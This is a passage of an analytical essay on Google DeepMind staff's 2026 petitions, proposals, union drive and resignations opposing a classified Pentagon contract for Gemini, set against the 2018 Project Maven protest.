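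Turner wrote a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and about 250 people in DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* puts the number at over 100 and reports that the signers wanted Dean to refuse any military deal that crossed red lines on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner chose Dean because he thought Google could do without 100 research engineers but not without a few stars. He hoped Dean would tell Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that Dean would leave if Google signed the deal. Hirschman calls this a threat of exit, but here the employees needed someone else to make it for them.

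Dean publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit, and he had lunch with Turner in March. But the final contract contained no binding limits, so Turner guesses in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Dean never threatened to resign. Dean may also have made the threat and failed to get such limits. He left Google by early August, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

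Senior managers repeatedly told staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted by Transformer. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that Google had mainly responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts.

On Monday 27 April, more than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter, and the number of signatories soon passed 600. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, and two-thirds agreed to be named. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, disclose its current defence contracts, and create a standing ethics board with employee members, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

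The signers asked for a complete refusal because a classified network is cut off from the internet, so Google could not see what the Pentagon did with its models. They wrote that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They based their duty to speak on their own position, writing that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", as SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026) reported. In the passages that the press quoted, they did not appeal to any company text.

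Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day. Managers probably gave little thought to a letter that arrived so late in the negotiations. The Maven protesters had more time because the contract they opposed was already running, and Google only had to let it expire.

Google confirmed that it had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access to its models. The Information, a technology news site, reported the main terms:

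- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" either.
- Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, as The Jerusalem Post quotes the agreement.
- Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

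The second of these terms resembles the old pledge, but experts told Nolan that it does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. An employee relying on it would first have to discover a breach on a network that Google cannot see, and even then Google would have no contractual power to stop a lawful use. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract also seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic mass surveillance, which Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

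Google did not announce the deal to its staff. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind scientist, said he was "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*.

The next day Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, addressed employees' concerns in a memo without confirming that the contract existed (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote. This history is selective, since Google dropped Maven, withdrew from JEDI and used to exit the military contracts of companies it bought. Walker added that Google supports the consensus that current AI tools are not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. That statement does not commit Google to withholding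 its tools from those uses.

Google said publicly that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Around a thousand employees had signed the letter by early May, but Google kept the contract.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

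Employees could still quote the deleted pledge, but only as evidence that Google had gone back on its word. In 2024, a DeepMind employee could argue that a contract broke the company's rule, but in 2026 employees were arguing that the company used to have a rule, and managers could accept that without changing anything.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the February 2025 blog post announcing the new principles, but he said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that this cannot be true because Google had removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. On his last day, Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, and many colleagues told him they were disappointed.

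Hassabis could have meant that Google still applied the same balancing test, which it kept in 2025 when it removed the exceptions. Turner replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. By that definition, a company doesn't have a principle if its only rule is to weigh each case as it arises.

Hassabis had also given a reason for the change, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing had changed. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that when *Time* magazine asked him whether the new policy was a compromise, he said no and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty. He said Google needed to work with governments because "we can't take for granted anymore democratic values are going to win out."

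Turner replies that even if democracies need autonomous weapons to survive, Google does not have to give the Pentagon everything it asks for. It could supply missile defence and refuse untargeted profiling of citizens. Hassabis's argument is a reason to work with democratic governments, but not to give up the right to refuse particular uses.

### DeepMind's sale and the executives' pledges

Google could rewrite the AI Principles, but dissenters had two older promises that it could not simply edit on its website.

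DeepMind's founders obtained the first commitment when they sold the laboratory to Google in 2014. According to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes, the sale agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Google also agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI that DeepMind built. According to Lovely, the founders had turned down twice as much money from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg refused to guarantee such a board.

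This promise was stricter than the AI Principles, because it excluded every military use and not just weapons. The founders had also given something up to get it, which is good evidence that they meant it. But the promise was part of an agreement between the founders and Google, so an employee who joined DeepMind ten years later was not a party to it. Hassabis, who was one of the people with most reason to insist on it, had defended the change of policy. The ethics board, which met in 2015 and did not meet again, had not lasted either.

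In 2018, Dean, Hassabis and other senior figures made the second promise by signing a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised the pledge, and DeepMind also signed it as an organisation. Because the senior figures signed as individuals, a new company policy does not release them from it.

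Turner argues that someone who signed the pledge and works at Google after the Pentagon deal has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. He thinks supplying the best available AI to a military that wants autonomous weapons, while giving up the right to restrict how the AI is used, amounts to supporting those weapons.

A signer could reasonably dispute this. Google sold general-purpose models, and a DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that such models are still too large and slow to run on something like a drone. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini in connection with autonomous weapons, but nobody has shown that it does. The pledge also doesn't mention surveillance, the other main objection to the deal. Still, Turner's first option calls only for an explanation, and the uncertainty makes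 one more necessary, because signers who can't find out how the Pentagon is using Gemini can't know whether they are keeping their pledge.

Turner's approach also had a practical weakness, because appealing to a personal pledge embarrasses the people who signed it, and they tend to be the executives who sympathise most with the dissenters. Managers who had never promised anything, including those selling cloud services, could not be accused of breaking a promise. Dean went further than any other Google executive by supporting Anthropic in court, yet he received more criticism from Turner than most of those who did nothing.

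### Turner's 25-page proposal

Turner also tried to write a replacement for the missing rule. In March 2026, he used vacation days to draft 25 pages of contract terms and oversight procedures, and got comments from experts in military and surveillance law. He proposed that Google refuse both untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, but allow uses such as missile defence.

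A review body of seven people would advise on contracts:

1. The chief scientist would appoint the members. The cloud division would hold two of the seven seats, and members would not judge their own deals.
2. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days.
3. It would advise Google's leaders in private. But if they overrode its advice, the fact would appear in an annual report to all AI employees.
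4. If Google wanted to dissolve the body, it would have to give notice and disclose any breaches that the body had found and the company had not yet fixed.

The last two rules address weaknesses in Google's earlier arrangements. Employees often did not know that a review had taken place, and Google had removed its prohibitions without announcing what it had removed. Under Turner's rules, Google's leaders could still have signed whatever they liked, but could not easily have hidden that they did so against advice. Employees would have had a formal review, the third degree of standing, and later some of the information they needed to ask for a justification.

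The plan relied heavily on Dean, the chief scientist. Turner made that role the starting point for everything else because he trusted Dean, but Dean did not take up his suggestion of leading the body. When Dean left that summer, the power to appoint new members would have passed to a successor chosen by the management the body was meant to check. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his contract terms, so Google would have had to give up the deal to adopt them.

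On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer, and Google signed less than four weeks after he wrote to Hassabis. Turner had no recognised procedure to follow and could not make anyone finish the review.

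Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but had then decided to build "real trust" and have a seat "at the table" when a safety issue came up. DeepMind's ethics board met once, which gives some support to his view that formal bodies can fail. But the Pentagon deal counts against his alternative, because he had a seat at the table and the contract still contained no binding limit on the uses that worried his staff. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, though outsiders cannot check this.

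### The union drive in London

Trade unions offered DeepMind's British staff a way to negotiate without relying on the company's published statements or its executives' consciences. In early May, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. They asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as representatives of at least 1,000 people connected with the London office.

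The CWU members wanted Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that some staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would hold back work that significantly improves products such as Gemini.

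Many headlines announced that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google was right that there had been no ballot of all the staff, and the CWU was right that its members had voted. But people who have already joined a union are likely to favour recognising it, so the 98% vote in favour is weak evidence of what the rest of the office thinks.

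On 19 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. That opened a period of 20 working days, which the parties could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can order an employer to recognise a union, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

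As of 1 December, the staff had not voted. Steinhorn reports that an election is approaching in an office of about 1,200 people, and that the unions will win if more people vote for them than against. Organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

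Even if the organisers win recognition, they may not get to negotiate about the pledge. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that when Google turned down voluntary recognition, it described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Management now argues that employees can negotiate only over subjects like these, not over which contracts they work on. That is a serious obstacle, because when a union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, a British employer has to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more.

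The organisers could still use their bargaining power over pay and hours to press for a clause on weapons, or reach a broader agreement to avoid a dispute. Google would find it harder to quietly remove a restored pledge from a union agreement than from its website. The union could also keep pressing for the pledge after its current supporters had left.

### Resignations and a letter to the government

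Turner left on 9 June without joining another AI company. At the time he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. The headline *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) repeats Mayrhofer's verdict on his employer.

Liguori resigned in October. She had worked at DeepMind since 2023, at first on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, and had signed the April letter and supported the union. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using a mixture of sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She had applied a balancing test and reached the opposite conclusion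 from Google, but she had no way to make the company adopt hers.

When Liguori left, she published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which forbids them to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to change the clause in existing contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in the London office at such restrictions. Liguori moved management by publishing a private document that embarrassed it, after colleagues who quoted the company's published values had achieved very little.

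Other AI company employees appealed to the US government instead of their employers. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems that build better AI systems, not about weapons.

A letter to a government does not depend on what any company has promised. Government action can bind every American company at once, which addresses the complaint that a cautious company will lose to its rivals. The signers were not necessarily opposing their managers. In September, Hassabis was among the company leaders who backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown.

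The same route is much less promising for opponents of the Pentagon deal, because the government they would be asking for protection is also the customer. Congress could still limit the military's use of AI, and Turner concludes that legislation will eventually be necessary. But according to Axios, Congress was far from passing any at the time of the deal.

### Where Google still showed restraint

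Google still turned down some military work after it withdrew the pledge. In February 2026, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarm technology after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Its exit became public the day after it signed its classified AI deal with the Pentagon.

Google's decision to leave shows that a balancing test can still lead to a refusal, and that reviewers were still doing some of the work they had done under the old principles. Google seems to have acted without a public protest, as it did with facial recognition and credit scoring in earlier years. It is unclear how much the ethics review mattered compared with other reasons for leaving.

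The contest was also easier to review, because a drone swarm is a specific project with a fairly obvious military purpose, and reviewers can examine it before Google commits itself. Under any-lawful-use terms, Google approves the contract once and the Pentagon chooses the uses afterwards. Turner applies this point to the balancing test, arguing that Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of a use it will never hear about.

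The 2018 protest also continued to affect how some Pentagon officials saw Google. The *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that they were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven. Their doubts had grown after Dean and other Google employees supported Anthropic's lawsuit, and some worried that Google might sign and then back out again.

Employees had therefore made Google a less attractive supplier eight years after their protest and a year after the pledge was withdrawn, which is evidence that they still had some influence. But this may have worked against them in the negotiations, because a company that wants to reassure a nervous customer has a reason to offer generous terms. Google's terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, though no report establishes that Google offered them for this reason.

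### Why 2026 ended differently from 2018

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company text | A motto | A balancing test and a deleted prohibition |
| Signers | More than 4,000 | About 250 to Dean; over 600 to Pichai, later around 1,000 |
| Contract | $15 million over 18 months for one drone programme | Any lawful use of Gemini on classified networks |
| Rivals | Microsoft and Amazon also worked with the Pentagon | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms; Anthropic had refused |
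| Job market | Staff feared for recruitment | Layoffs across the industry, but top AI researchers still scarce |
| Internal channels | Open mailing lists | Many lists and the internal social network closed |
| Government pressure | Officials complained | The government had punished Anthropic |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google kept the contract |

The difference in the number of signers is large, but the two protests took place under different conditions. Maven's protesters collected signatures for months, while the letter to Pichai had about 600 when Google signed the deal. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some employees did not know about it because Google had said nothing internally about the negotiations. Google had also closed many of its internal mailing lists since Maven.

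Closed channels cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Google workers could still gather thousands of names, at least when their own jobs were at stake. In July 2026, more than 4,500 of them signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). Since people who fear losing their jobs are less likely to threaten to quit, the petition also supports the view of Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, that layoffs have weakened workers' bargaining position.

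DeepMind's researchers are a partial exception. Steinhorn reports that the lab has had no layoffs in years and that it worries about losing staff. Lovely argues that leading AI researchers are close to the peak of their power, because companies can't yet replace them with the systems they are building. But only a few people are known to have left over the Pentagon deal, compared with about a dozen who resigned over Maven. A threat to quit is not very credible if almost everyone stays after the company does what they warned against.

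The 2026 contract was harder to give up than Maven, which was a small job with an end date. The new deal opened up classified work in general, at a time when the Pentagon was asking for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in a single year, according to The Next Web. Google's rivals had also made it easier to sign. In 2018, the Maven protesters had to answer the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, but by April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same terms that Google's staff opposed.

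Government pressure is probably the most important difference. In 2018, Google lost little by leaving Maven. In 2026, the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business for insisting on limits, and the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July to accept any-lawful-use terms. Even a management that agreed with its staff would have had to consider the consequences of refusing. This pressure does not excuse everything in the contract, since OpenAI faced it too and apparently kept more control over its safety systems.

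The Maven protesters won by appealing to Google's motto, before Google had written a weapons pledge, so the lack of a pledge is a poor explanation for why the protest against the Gemini deal did not succeed. While the pledge was in force, Google still took on Nimbus and took part in JEDI's successor. Google could also have defended the 2026 deal under the old wording by arguing that injuring people is not Gemini's "principal purpose".

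Google may also have removed the pledge and accepted the deal for the same reason. It had been rebuilding its military business since at least 2021, and a company that wants military work has reason both to delete a ban on weapons and to sign contracts that might have broken it. If so, only a different management would have kept the pledge, and that management might have refused the deal even without it.

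The effect of withdrawing the pledge shows more clearly in how managers answered staff. When staff asked about military customers in 2021 and 2024, Thomas Kurian and Lila Ibrahim both accepted that they had to answer in terms of the AI Principles. In 2026, Walker could write to staff about Google's pride in its defence work without mentioning the contract or naming anything Google would refuse to do.

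Employees had also lost a useful precedent. Google left the JEDI competition saying it could not be assured that the work would align with its AI Principles. It had even less assurance about work on a classified network, which it could not see into and where it could not veto the customer's decisions. If the weapons clause had still been in place, employees could have asked at a staff meeting why the reason for leaving JEDI no longer applied.
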